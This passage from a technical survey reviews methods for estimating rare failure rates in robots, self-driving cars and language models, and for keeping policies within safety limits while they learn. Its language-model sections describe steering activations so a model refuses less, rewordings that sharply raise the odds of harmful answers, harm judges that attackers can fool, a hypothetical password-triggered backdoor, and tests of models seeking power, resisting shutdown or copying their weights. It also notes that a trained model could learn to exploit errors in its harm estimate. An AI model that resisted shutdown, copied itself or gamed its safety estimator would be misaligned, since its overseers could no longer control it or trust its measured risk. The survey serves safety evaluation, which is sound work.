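The same problem arises even when the agent stays the same. Suppose an agent fails when a sensor error, which follows a standard normal distribution, is above 3 or below −3. The failure rate is 0.0027. A designer who knows only about the failures above 3 draws test errors from a normal distribution centred on 3. About half the tests fail, and the estimate settles near 0.00135, half the true rate. An error below −3 would appear in about one in a billion tests, with an importance weight of at least 729,000.

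Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, prove a general version of this result, in which the true relative error grows exponentially as failures become rarer but the error calculated from the tests very probably looks acceptable. In a two-dimensional example with two types of failure, a sampler that found only one type gave estimates about 50 percent too low, often with a calculated error below 5 percent. A sampler that could represent both types did well.

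Bai and Huang (2021), in *Over-Conservativeness of Variance-Based Efficiency Criteria and Probabilistic Efficiency in Rare-Event Simulation*, argue that the standard theory is too strict, because an estimate can still be accurate if it misses a less significant type of failure. If the most likely type accounts for 99 percent of the risk, leaving out the rest lowers the estimate by 1 percent. This argument is reasonable when failures are extremely rare and one type dominates. It doesn't help a designer who has found one type of failure and doesn't know how likely the others are.

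One safeguard is to draw half the tests from the usual distribution of starting states. No importance weight can then exceed 2, so the method never needs more than about twice as many episodes as random testing. However, if a type of failure is too rare for random tests to find, this half of the tests will probably miss it too.

### Steering a whole episode

Choosing how an episode starts gives the tester little control over it if it is long. In a simulator, the tester can also choose later chance events, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's next step. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation* (Corso, Kim and colleagues, 2022) treats choosing these events as a reinforcement learning problem. The agent under test becomes part of the environment, and a second learner chooses disturbances that might make it fail.

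To compute an episode's weight, the tester divides each disturbance's normal probability by its probability under the sampler, then multiplies these ratios across all steps. Such products made old deliveries nearly worthless as evidence about a new policy, but here the tester can train the sampler to keep the weights of failing episodes similar. An ideal sampler would draw only failing episodes, in proportion to how often they normally occur. Every weight would then equal the failure rate p, so one episode would be enough. But constructing this sampler exactly would require already knowing p.

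Corso and colleagues tested their samplers on a pendulum that a controller had to keep upright against random pushes. The pendulum fell to the left or right about twice in 100,000 episodes. When the pushes could have any strength, a single sampler tended to learn falls in only one direction, and its estimates were on average 51 percent too low, with very little variation between trials. With two samplers, each learned a different direction, and the average error dropped to 10 percent. Preliminary tests with many disturbances per step failed.

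*Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) presents a better way to train such samplers. A sampler needs examples of failures to learn where they occur, but at first it rarely produces any. The method therefore gives partial credit to episodes that come close to failing. It also keeps a collection of episodes and replaces them with new ones so that the collection gradually comes to resemble the true mix of failures. On the pendulum, the sampler learned to push in whichever direction the pendulum was already leaning, so it produced both types of fall.

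| System | Failure rate | Error of random testing | Error of an older sampler | Error of the new sampler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 1 in 51,000 | 81% | 53% | 6% |
| Car approaching a pedestrian | 1 in 17,000 | 28% | 22% | 9% |
| Aircraft avoiding another aircraft | 1 in 45,000 | 54% | 26% | 18% |
| F-16 avoiding the ground | 1 in 15,000 | 74% | 113% | 9% |

Each error is the average distance from the true rate over ten trials of 50,000 episodes. Delecki and colleagues calculated the "true" rates from 10 million random episodes. For the pendulum, that sample contains only about 200 failures, so the "true" rate itself has an error of about 7 percent. The new sampler is clearly better than the older one, which ignores the current state when it chooses a disturbance, but its 6 percent error on the pendulum is too small to measure reliably this way. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative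 Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates for language models that importance sampling also works when the chance events come from the agent's own choices.

### Approaching a failure in stages

Splitting methods estimate a small probability as a product of larger ones. For the delivery robot, the stages could be distances from a person:

P(contact) = P(within 1 m) × P(within 50 cm, given within 1 m) × P(within 20 cm, given within 50 cm) × P(contact, given within 20 cm).

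The simulator first runs ordinary deliveries and saves its complete state whenever the robot comes within a metre of someone. It then restarts from these saved states with new random events to measure how often the robot gets within 50 centimetres, and repeats the process for closer approaches. Multiplying the probabilities from all four stages gives the estimated failure rate, which is 0.0001 if each probability is 0.1. With 1,000 independent runs per stage, or 4,000 in total, this estimate has a relative standard error of about 19 percent. Random testing would need about 280,000 episodes for the same precision.

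The advantage grows as failures become rarer. Estimating a failure rate of one in 100 million with an error of 27 percent takes eight such stages and 8,000 runs, while random testing would take about 1.4 billion episodes. According to *SCARCE* (2026), the amount of testing needed grows with the logarithm of 1/p instead of with 1/p. Well-designed importance sampling can achieve similar growth, according to *Safe Start* (2026).

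Splitting needs a measure of how close an episode is to failing, and that measure has to start to change before the failure happens. A robot's distance from people may change too late, because if someone suddenly comes out of a doorway, the robot may go from a safe distance to a collision in a second. Uesato and colleagues left splitting out of their comparison because they had only a yes-or-no failure signal.

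Splitting can also miss types of failure. If most of the saved near misses come from the kitchen, later stages explore it further and may never reach the glass door. In Arief and colleagues' two-dimensional example, splitting gave estimates 30 to 40 percent too low. Kanjilal and Bect (2026), in *Directional subset simulation method for reliability analysis*, address this by choosing each stage so that samples survive in several directions. *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability* (2025) combines splitting with importance sampling for the same purpose.

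The saved states can also be used to compare versions of a policy that keeps changing. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026) compares ways of managing a network by restarting each from the same nearly critical states. A designer could test a robot's policy the same way before and after an update. The comparison would cover only the dangers the old policy had reached, so it would miss new ones the update introduced.

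### Accelerated driving tests

Vehicle testing has been one of the main uses of these methods. Arief and colleagues simulated an automated car following a human driver for 60 seconds, with a random change in the driver's acceleration every four seconds. None of their 10,000 random runs ended in a crash. Their method needed about 1,000 runs, or 400 seconds of computing, to assess whether the crash rate was below one in 100 million. They estimate that random testing would have taken 3.7 months.

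One method avoids missing a type of crash by calculating an upper bound on the probability of a crash. It assumes that making a dangerous situation more extreme never makes it safe. It therefore counts every situation as a possible crash unless a more extreme one ended safely, and estimates the total probability of these possible crashes. The bound can be too high, but it cannot leave out a type of crash if the assumption is true. The assumption is plausible for a lead car that brakes harder, but it can fail for a pedestrian, because someone who crosses faster may be out of the way before the car arrives.

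More recent work uses diffusion models, the type of neural network behind many image generators, to produce varied failures. In *Diffusion Models for Safety Validation of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025), such a model covered about 80 percent of the range of failures that random testing had found at an intersection. An older sampler produced too many unlikely failures. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers* (2025) describes a single model for traffic from four directions that learned mostly failures involving cars from the north, where failures were most common, and missed other types. Training a separate model for each direction solved the problem, but this works only if the designer knows the relevant categories in advance.

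Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, were the first to try two of these search methods on commercial self-driving software. In their simulation, another vehicle cut in front of a truck while random errors distorted the truck's estimate of its position. No collisions occurred in 2,000 random episodes. Each search method trained for 1,000 episodes before testing. Adaptive stress testing, which rewards a learner for causing collisions with likely errors, produced collisions in 94.6 percent of 300 test episodes, while a diffusion model produced them in 3.1 percent.

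Neither percentage is the truck's failure rate. The 94.6 percent came mostly from repeating one pattern of errors, which were far less likely than those the diffusion model found. The 2,000 random episodes put an upper confidence bound of 0.15 percent on the failure rate, but only under the assumed sensor errors, which Warner and colleagues based on a safety specification instead of measurements. The search still helped with diagnosis. Of nine collisions the diffusion model produced, four were physically unavoidable by the time the truck had to brake, and the planning software caused the other five.

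*Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DiffTilt)* (2026) proves that its search method, which favours dangerous cases, is an exact form of importance sampling, so weighting the failures it finds could in principle give an estimate of the failure rate. The result depends on a learned model of how often each situation occurs, and any error in that model affects the estimated rate.

### Why most of these methods need a simulator

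In a real building, the designer can choose the robot's route and departure time, but cannot control when someone steps backwards or what errors a sensor makes. The designer also cannot save the state of a corridor just before a near miss and replay it 1,000 times. Only methods that choose the starting conditions can work there, and even they cause about as many collisions as random testing for the same precision.

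In *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model*, He, Tian and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm pick up a banana and put it down, and used a learned risk score to guide where they placed the objects. They estimated a failure rate of 3.7 percent for their best policy, compared with 11.2 percent for the original one. Both figures are imprecise, because the trials were weighted so unevenly that the 50 trials were worth only about 12 equally weighted ones. They warn that looking for failures can lead to more collisions and dropped objects, and they kept the robot away from people.

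Every weight also depends on how often the situation occurs in normal operation. If the designer believes that 1 percent of deliveries cross the kitchen at lunchtime and the true figure is 3 percent, the estimated risk from those deliveries will be a third of the true value, however many tests the designer runs. A simulator adds errors about what happens next. If simulated people always step aside, the tests will miss collisions with people who don't, whatever starting situations the designer chooses.

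Real tests can correct these errors through a control variate, which leaves the normal distribution of tests unchanged. Let g(x) be a simulator's or a neural network's prediction of the failure probability from start x. The estimate is

average of [C − g(x)] over the real tests + average of g(x) over many normal starts.

The predictions cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased even if the predictions are poor. *Learned Control Variates for Rare Grid-Outage Estimation at Electric Vehicle Charging Stations* (2026) contrasts this with learned importance sampling, whose quality depends on how well the sampler covers the failures. *X4Val* (2026) learns its predictions from both simulated and real data, which can include data from earlier versions of the policy. The method suits a policy that keeps changing, because the old data can reduce the variance without biasing the estimate.

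But a control variate helps little when chance events after the start decide the outcome. In the example where 1 percent of starts fail 1 percent of the time and the rest never fail, perfect predictions of f(x) reduce the variance by only 1 percent. Importance sampling with the same information needs 100 times fewer episodes. To match that, a control variate would need predictions that identify nearly every individual episode that will fail.

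## Rare harmful outputs of language models

The developer of a language model can give it the same prompt 10,000 times, whereas the designer of a delivery robot cannot replay a near miss in a real corridor. A harmful answer in such a test hurts nobody unless someone acts on it. The developer can also calculate the exact probability of any given answer, because the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). But Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that evaluations typically use hundreds or thousands of queries, while models in use process billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in testing can therefore happen every day in use.

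### Training with a limit on harm

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, a separate neural network called a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write responses that the reward model scores highly. This single score must reflect both helpfulness and harmlessness, which conflict when someone asks for help with a crime.

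Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated the two and wrote the task as a constrained Markov decision process. The language model is the policy, an episode is one response to one prompt, and a harmful response is an incident. A reward model R scores helpfulness and a cost model C scores harm. For two responses y and y′ to prompt x, the predicted probability that people find y more helpful is

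1 / (1 + e^−(R(x, y) − R(x, y′))),

so a response that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of comparisons. The cost model learns in the same way from judgements of which response is more harmful. It also learns from labels that mark each response as safe or harmful, which push the costs of harmful responses above zero and those of safe responses below it.

Ideally, every response would have a cost of at most zero. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning and limited the average instead:

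maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ τ,

where τ is zero or, for a stricter limit, negative. A moving average of recent costs drives the multiplier. The researchers trained a model with seven billion parameters in three rounds, collecting new prompts and judgements for each. On their test prompts, the share of responses that people labelled harmful fell from 53 to 2.5 percent. Many of those prompts were meant to provoke harm, so neither figure is a failure rate for ordinary use.

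### What the average hides

By Markov's inequality, a limit on the average number of incidents also limits the failure rate, but the inequality applies to costs only if they are never negative. In Safe RLHF, safe responses have negative costs, which can offset the positive costs of harmful ones. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. In their example, one response has a cost of −10 and another has a cost of 5. The average is −2.5, which satisfies a limit of zero even though the second response is harmful. With these two costs, up to two thirds of all responses could be harmful before the average exceeded the limit.

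Their method, RePO, replaces C with max(C, 0), so a very cautious answer to one prompt no longer offsets a harmful answer to another. They compared it with Safe RLHF on Llama-3.2-3B, a model with three billion parameters.

| | Average cost | Safe responses, according to the cost model | Safe responses, according to GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 7.51 | 42% | 22% |
| Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 77% | 46% |
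| RePO | −12.43 | 91% | 69% |

Safe RLHF kept average cost well below its limit of zero, yet its own cost model rated 23 percent of the responses harmful. GPT-4 rated a much larger share harmful for every method. The two models rated mostly different prompts, so the gap does not measure the cost model's error, but both ranked the methods in the same order.

Assigning a cost of 1 to every harmful response and 0 to every safe one would also prevent safe responses from offsetting harmful ones, but it would not distinguish more harmful responses from less harmful ones. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost, it reduced harm much less than their cost model did.

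### Confidence tests and limits on the tail

An average over a training batch is only an estimate, so a model can appear to meet the limit by chance. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) add a test at the end. Their method, HC-RLHF, sets some prompts aside, trains the model against a deliberately pessimistic estimate of its cost, and then calculates an upper confidence bound on the average cost over the reserved prompts:

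average cost + t × (standard deviation / √m),

where m is the number of reserved prompts and t depends on the required confidence. If the bound exceeds the limit, the method returns "No Solution Found" instead of a model. With 4,000 prompts, a standard deviation of 10 and 90 percent confidence, the measured average has to be about 0.2 below the limit.

In 30 trials at this confidence level, HC-RLHF never returned a model that exceeded the limit. This puts the 95 percent upper bound on its error rate at 9.5 percent, just below the guaranteed maximum of 10 percent. However, every candidate passed the final test, so the trials do not show how well the test rejects a bad one. The test also checks only the average cost, so a model like the Safe RLHF one in the table, with an average of −6.92, would almost certainly pass at a limit of zero despite its many harmful responses.

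Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation*, constrain the whole distribution of costs. Their method, RAD, sorts the responses of the new model and of the model before safety training by cost, and compares the two at each quantile: the median with the median, the worst hundredth with the worst hundredth, and so on. The constraint is

∫ w(q) max(Q_old(q) − Q_new(q), 0) dq ≥ κ,

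where Q(q) is the cost at quantile q, κ is the required improvement, and w sets how much each quantile counts. Giving weight only to the highest costs produces a constraint related to CVaR, the average over the worst responses.

This formula adds up improvements without subtracting deteriorations. With equal weights, a large improvement in typical responses could satisfy it even if the worst responses got worse. The paper's guarantee of lower risk therefore applies in full only when no quantile with positive weight gets worse, which the paper describes as typical near the end of training.

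According to the cost model, 97 percent of responses were safe with the CVaR weights, compared with 93 percent for Safe RLHF and 55 percent before safety training. With equal weights, 92 percent were safe, so the gain came from emphasising the worst responses. On HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts not used in training, GPT-4o-mini rated the CVaR version's response less harmful in 29 percent of comparisons and Safe RLHF's in 25 percent, with ties in the rest. These shares varied by seven or eight percentage points between training runs, so the four-point difference could easily be due to chance.

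None of these tests is large enough to rule out rare harms. Even if a model gave 4,000 safe responses in a row, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate, by the rule of three, would be 0.00075, or 750 harmful responses per million.

### Extrapolating from the riskiest queries

Jones and colleagues get more information from each test query by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that the model's response shows the behaviour in question. Two queries may both produce safe responses in a test even though one has an elicitation probability of 10⁻³ and the other 10⁻¹². If n queries have elicitation probabilities p₁ to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful response is

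1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ).

Much of this risk often comes from the few queries with the highest probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one query in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that for large n

−ln Q(n) ≈ K n^(−k),

where K and k are positive constants. The researchers estimate both by fitting a straight line, on suitable logarithmic scales, to the ten highest probabilities in the test.

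Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 is above 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the rule it shrinks by another third each time the number of queries grows tenfold. One query in 10,000 should then be above about 0.002 (10⁻²·⁶⁷), and one in 100,000 above 0.017. A developer could therefore predict from 1,000 queries that a larger deployment will include some queries that produce harm about once in 60 attempts.

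The experiments covered requests for instructions to make ten dangerous chemicals and nine biological substances. The researchers used tests of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the risk from much larger sets, some about a thousand times as large. For comparison, they also fitted a normal distribution to the transformed probabilities of all the test queries.

| Forecast | Typical error of the scaling rule | Typical error of the normal distribution |
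|---|---|---|
| Highest elicitation probability in the larger set | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
| Share of queries above a chosen probability | factor of 6 to 7 | factor of 2,000 to 11,000 |
| Chance of at least one harmful response, from 1,000 test queries | factor of 20 | factor of 300 |

These factors come from the average error in powers of ten, which a few very bad forecasts can dominate. For the highest elicitation probability, 72 percent of forecasts were within a factor of ten. If the average covers the same forecasts, the other 28 percent must have been wrong by a factor of about 3,000 or more on average. Forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases with the scaling rule and 72 percent with the normal distribution. An underestimate could lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

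Most of these forecasts concerned the probability of one fixed harmful sentence or keyword, which can be calculated directly from the model's token probabilities. Real answers can express the same instructions in many ways. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 to 500 complete responses to each query and checked them for a keyword. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of only 1.5. This experiment covered only substances for which all 100 test queries had an elicitation probability below one half, since those are the cases in which a developer would need a forecast.

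The researchers also tested whether a model would seek power, resist being shut down or copy its own weights elsewhere. They used multiple-choice questions and varied the instructions that assign the model a role, such as health assistant. When no instruction in the test had made the harmful choice more likely than not, forecasts of the highest probability were again off by a factor of about 1.5. The researchers caution that a model's answers to such questions may not reflect its behavior in open-ended tasks.

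### Rare outputs of very small models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested methods for estimating how often a random input makes a particular token a model's first choice. The models were small, with one, two or four layers. Wu and Hilton ran each model on 4.3 billion inputs to get the true probabilities, so that they could check the estimates, and selected tokens with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method then had only 65,536 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

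Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the token and reweights them. Activation extrapolation instead uses activations, the numbers a model computes on the way to its output, so it doesn't need to find such an input. The better of its two versions records the final activations for n ordinary inputs and splits each set into two uncorrelated parts. Pairing every first part with every second part creates n² artificial sets of activations (4.3 billion from 65,536 inputs), and the estimate is the share of these that would produce the token. The method's weakness is that it treats the two parts as independent, though uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other.

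Importance sampling was the more accurate of the two approaches, and both beat ordinary sampling. Before scoring each method, Wu and Hilton adjusted its estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. A developer estimating the probability of a real, rare harm would not have those true probabilities and would have to rely on the unadjusted estimates, which would probably be less accurate.

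Activation extrapolation could still be useful where importance sampling fails to find inputs that produce the output in question. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function designed so that nobody can find an input that produces a chosen output. Importance sampling would find no such input, but treating the hash as random would give a good estimate of the chosen output's probability. An input that triggers misbehavior would be similarly hard to find if the model misbehaved only in response to a secret password, though that model's output could not simply be treated as random.

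### Sampling from an unsafe version of the model

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) looks for rare responses to a fixed query. Five models were given 313 harmful requests that were not worded to get around their safety training. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose the most probable next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6 percent of the requests. When it generated 10,000 randomly sampled responses to each request, 74 percent of the requests produced at least one harmful response. For Olmo-3-7B, the safest of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 18 percent.

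Generating 10,000 responses to every request is expensive, so the researchers used importance sampling with an altered copy of the model:

1. Compare the model's average activations on safe and unsafe examples.
2. Add a multiple of the difference to the activations while the copy writes, so that it refuses less often.
3. Mix the copy's token probabilities with those of the original model, and let the original finish the response after a set number of tokens.
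4. Reweight the harmful responses by the ratio of their probabilities under the two models.

Before making the estimates, they used a tenth of the requests to choose the strength of the change, the mixture and the point at which the original model takes over from the copy. An early handover makes the weights vary less than they would if the copy wrote the whole response, because every later token has the same probability under both models and contributes a ratio of 1.

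The estimates matched those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. Estimating a probability of about 10⁻⁴ took only 500 responses, while 500 ordinary responses would have a 5 percent chance of including a harmful one. But the reference figures came from 10,000 ordinary responses, which contain only one harmful response on average at that probability. The main comparison also left out requests for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful responses. The evidence for accuracy is therefore good at 10⁻² and weak at 10⁻⁴. Some of the study's estimates were as low as 5 × 10⁻¹², which ordinary sampling could not check at all. An estimate can also be too low if the altered copy rarely produces some type of harmful response.

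Small changes in wording greatly changed the estimated probability of a harmful response. Angell and colleagues had another language model rephrase each request 25 times without trying to disguise it. For one question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate for the model Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 0.19. A low estimate for one wording is therefore weak evidence that the model will respond safely when someone words the request differently.

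A forecast of the risk from new queries, based on 30 percent of the rephrased requests, was reliable when tested on the other 70 percent. But the requests were divided at random, so nearly every original question must have had versions in both groups. The result therefore supports predictions about new wordings of familiar questions more than predictions about new questions.

### Errors of the harm judge

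People cannot read millions of responses, so another model usually classifies them as harmful or safe. Its false alarms matter more as real harm becomes rarer. If it wrongly flags one safe response in 10,000, a set of 10,000 safe responses has a 63 percent chance of containing at least one flag. False alarms could therefore account for some of the 74 percent of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B seemed to produce harm.

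*SARSteer* (2025), a safety method for models that process audio, includes a comparison of a language-model judge with human annotators on 500 responses. The judge flagged 43 of the 314 responses that people considered safe and missed 3 of the 186 they considered unsafe. If f is the share of safe responses that a judge flags and m is the share of harmful ones it misses, the measured rate r and the true rate p are related by

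r = p(1 − m) + (1 − p)f, so p = (r − f) / (1 − f − m).

This correction works well when harm is common but poorly when it is rare. Suppose the true rate is 0.0001 and the judge flags one safe response in 1,000. The measured rate is then about 0.0011, and a 10 percent error in f changes the corrected estimate by as much as the true rate. Measuring f that precisely takes about 100 false alarms, which requires human labels on about 100,000 safe responses. Having people check only the flagged responses, about 11 in every 10,000, takes far less labeling, but it does not recover any harm the judge missed.

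Language-model judges can be far less accurate when someone is trying to make a model misbehave. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) used 6,442 human-verified examples and found that they were on average only slightly better than chance in adversarial tests. False alarms especially benefited attacks that make many attempts until one succeeds, so such an attack can appear more successful without producing more harm.

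A cost model used in training has to stay accurate under similar pressure, because the language model learns to write whatever the cost model rates as safe. Dai and colleagues' combined cost model classified 86 percent of test responses correctly. Training can favour harmful responses that the cost model misclassifies as safe, just as a robot's policy can favour actions whose risk its cost critic underestimates. A confidence test or a limit on the worst costs would not reveal this if it relied on the same cost model.

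### Changing queries and changing models

Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in deployment, and HC-RLHF relies on the same assumption about prompts. Past queries may represent future ones reasonably well for ordinary users. But an attacker changes a query after each refusal, and the effect of rewording on Phi-4 suggests that an estimate could quickly become irrelevant.

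The estimates also require the model to stay the same, and none of the three estimation studies tracked a rare failure rate during training. Safe RLHF keeps a running estimate during training, but it estimates the average cost rather than the probability of a rare harm. Repeating Angell and colleagues' main measurement after every update would take 1,000 responses to each of 313 requests, or 313,000 responses per version. The altered copy would also have to change, because its steering direction and other settings were chosen for one particular model.

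Jones and colleagues suggest monitoring the highest elicitation probability after release, as a warning that a model is close to producing some harmful behaviour. Wu and Hilton propose training a model to reduce the estimated probability of a rare harm. The model could then also learn to exploit errors in the estimate, for example by making the two parts of its activations depend on each other in a way that the method does not account for.

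## Keeping every policy within the limit while learning

A safety guarantee that covers all of learning must include the agent's first action, which it takes before it has any data. Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026) point out in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* that an agent with no knowledge of its costs cannot certify any state as safe, so nothing would constrain that first action. As, Sukhija and colleagues (2024) call safety without any prior knowledge unrealistic in *ACTSAFE*.

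The designer therefore has to supply some knowledge in advance. This knowledge can be a policy that already keeps to the limit, a model of how the environment responds to actions, or an assumption that similar states and actions carry similar risks. Most methods need more than one of these.

### What zero violation allows

In this literature, zero violation means that every policy the agent uses has an expected incident frequency of at most d. With d = 0.005, the delivery robot can still have 50 collisions in 10,000 deliveries without a violation. Murali and colleagues consider this guarantee insufficient where one incident can cause serious damage, and require every visited state to be safe with high probability.

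If some policies do exceed the limit, researchers add up the excess over all K episodes. Liu, Zhou and colleagues, in *Learning Policies with Zero or Bounded Constraint Violation for Constrained MDPs*, define the cumulative violation as

max( 0, Σ (J_c(π_k) − d) ),

where π_k is the policy in episode k. The sum includes negative terms, so safe episodes can cancel unsafe ones. Suppose the robot takes the fast route on its first 100 deliveries, with a collision probability of 0.02, and the slow route on the next 375, with a probability of 0.001. The excess is 100 × 0.015 = 1.5 for the first group and 375 × (−0.004) = −1.5 for the second. The cumulative violation is zero, although the first 100 policies caused collisions at four times the permitted rate.

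Letting positive and negative terms cancel is reasonable if only the total number of collisions matters, since 475 deliveries at the limit would cause the same number. But the cumulative violation, like the cost rate, can hide a dangerous period. Adding up only the positive terms, as Zuo and colleagues do for step-wise limits, gives 1.5 and reveals that period.

### Optimism about reward, pessimism about cost

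Suppose the designer knows that the slow route has a collision probability of 0.001 but knows nothing about the fast route. Let u be an upper confidence bound on the fast route's collision probability. The robot stays within the limit if it takes the fast route with a probability q that satisfies

uq + 0.001(1 − q) ≤ 0.005, so q ≤ 0.004/(u − 0.001).

The slow route leaves part of the allowance unused, so q can be 0.004 before the first trip, when u is 1. The robot can therefore try a completely unknown route on one delivery in 250. Each fast trip adds data, which usually lowers u and allows more fast trips. The table uses binomial upper bounds at 95 percent confidence, without the correction for repeated checks.

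| Fast trips so far | Collisions on them | Upper bound u | Permitted share of fast trips | True collision rate at that share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4% | 0.0011 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.26 | 1.6% | 0.0013 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.062 | 6.6% | 0.0023 |
| 1,000 | 20 | 0.029 | 14% | 0.0037 |
| 10,000 | 200 | 0.022 | 19% | 0.0045 |

The share of fast trips approaches the ideal 21 percent from below. Caution slows learning at the start, and the first ten fast trips take about 1,400 deliveries. If the slow route's collision probability were 0.0049 instead of 0.001, the robot could try the unknown fast route only once in 10,000 deliveries.

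Pessimism about cost keeps the robot safe, but it gives the robot no reason to try the fast route. If the robot also assumed a low reward for anything unfamiliar, it would stay on the slow route for good. The method therefore assumes a high reward for unfamiliar actions and a high cost. Liu and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm, OptPess-LP, for problems with a finite number of states. Before each episode, the algorithm does the following:

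1. Estimate the transition probabilities, rewards and costs from all earlier episodes.
2. For each state, action and step, calculate the uncertainty β = √(Z/N), where N is the number of earlier visits and Z grows slowly with the size of the problem and the required confidence.
3. Add a multiple of β to the estimated reward, and (1 + H|S|)β to the estimated cost, where H is the number of steps per episode and |S| the number of states. The factor H|S| allows for errors in the transition probabilities.
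4. Calculate the cost of the known safe policy π₀ with these raised costs. If it is at least halfway from π₀'s true cost c₀ to the limit d, run π₀ again.
5. Otherwise, use a linear program to find the policy with the highest raised reward among those whose raised cost is at most d, and run that policy.

The multiple of β added to the reward has to be especially large because, early on, the raised costs may rule out the best policy, leaving the algorithm able to use only a mixture of that policy and π₀. The larger bonus raises the mixture's estimated reward to at least the best policy's true reward, so the algorithm keeps collecting the data it needs before it can use the best policy.

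### What the regret theorem promises

Regret is the total reward lost during learning, compared with using the best policy within the limit from the start:

Σ (J_r(π*) − J_r(π_k)).

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, OptPess-LP has zero violation and a regret of order

[H³/(d − c₀)] √(|S|³ |A| K),

where |A| is the number of actions and the formula leaves out logarithmic factors. Because regret grows with √K, the average loss per episode halves when the number of episodes quadruples. Earlier algorithms also had a regret of order √K, but their violation grew at the same rate.

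The theorem describes long-run growth and is of little use for predicting a particular training run. For a tiny problem with ten states, two actions and ten steps, where π₀ is 0.004 below the limit, the bound is about 11 million times √K, leaving out constants and logarithms. Each episode has a total reward between 0 and 10, so the regret over K episodes cannot exceed 10K. The bound falls below this maximum only after more than a trillion episodes.

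Rare incidents also make OptPess-LP very slow. Even if the robot only chooses a route, with one state and one step, the algorithm has to run π₀ until 2β is below 0.002. For 100 million planned deliveries and 95 percent confidence, that takes about 25 million deliveries on the slow route, or 190 years of driving. The formula for β gives the same value for a cost that occurs half the time as for one that occurs once in 1,000 times. Binomial bounds are tighter when incidents are rare, which is why the robot in the table could start exploring immediately. A sharper bound would therefore shorten the wait a great deal, but the proof would have to be adapted.

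### More or less prior knowledge

*Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (Zheng and Ratliff, 2020) presents an earlier algorithm, C-UCRL, which assumes that the agent knows the transition probabilities and a safe baseline policy, and has to learn only the rewards and costs. The paper's example is a Mars rover that knows how it moves but not which places are hazardous. In episode k, the agent follows the baseline policy for h steps and a newly calculated policy for (k − 1)h steps. The baseline's share of all steps taken falls to 2 percent by the end of episode 100.

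With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy satisfies the limit on its long-run average. However, each policy runs for only a limited time, and this limit does not restrict what happens in the first steps after a policy change. Regret is of order T^(3/4) over T steps, so halving the average regret per step takes 16 times as many steps. Zheng and Ratliff also leave open how to ensure that the first linear program has a solution. In practice, they run the baseline until the program has one.

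If the agent knows no safe policy, a weaker result is still possible. Liu and colleagues' second algorithm, OptPess-PrimalDual, needs only the cost c₀ of some strictly safe policy, not the policy itself. After each episode it adjusts a multiplier, and it adds to the estimated cost a margin ε_k that shrinks roughly as 1/√k. The cumulative violation then stays below a constant, no matter how many episodes the algorithm runs.

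This constant can be enormous. Even for the problem with ten states, one of its factors is again over a trillion. Cumulative violation is also defined so that safe episodes cancel part of the earlier excess, and the margin eventually makes policies safer than the limit requires. Early policies can therefore be far from safe even when the violation is bounded.

*Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends zero violation to step-wise limits and to problems with several rewards, such as fast delivery and low battery use. After T episodes, its algorithm returns a safe policy whose shortfall is of order 1/√T. A second version explores before anyone has decided how to weigh the rewards, and can then calculate a policy for any weighting without exploring further.

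Their results show clearly how the guarantee depends on prior knowledge:

| What the agent knows about a strictly safe policy | Cumulative violation |
|---|---|
| The policy and its cost | zero |
| The policy, but not its cost | zero |
| That one exists, but neither the policy nor its cost | at most a constant |

In the second case, the agent runs the known policy and estimates its cost conservatively. In the third, it must first find a safe policy and can violate the limit while searching. Knowing a safe policy therefore matters more than knowing its exact cost.

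### A barrier at the limit

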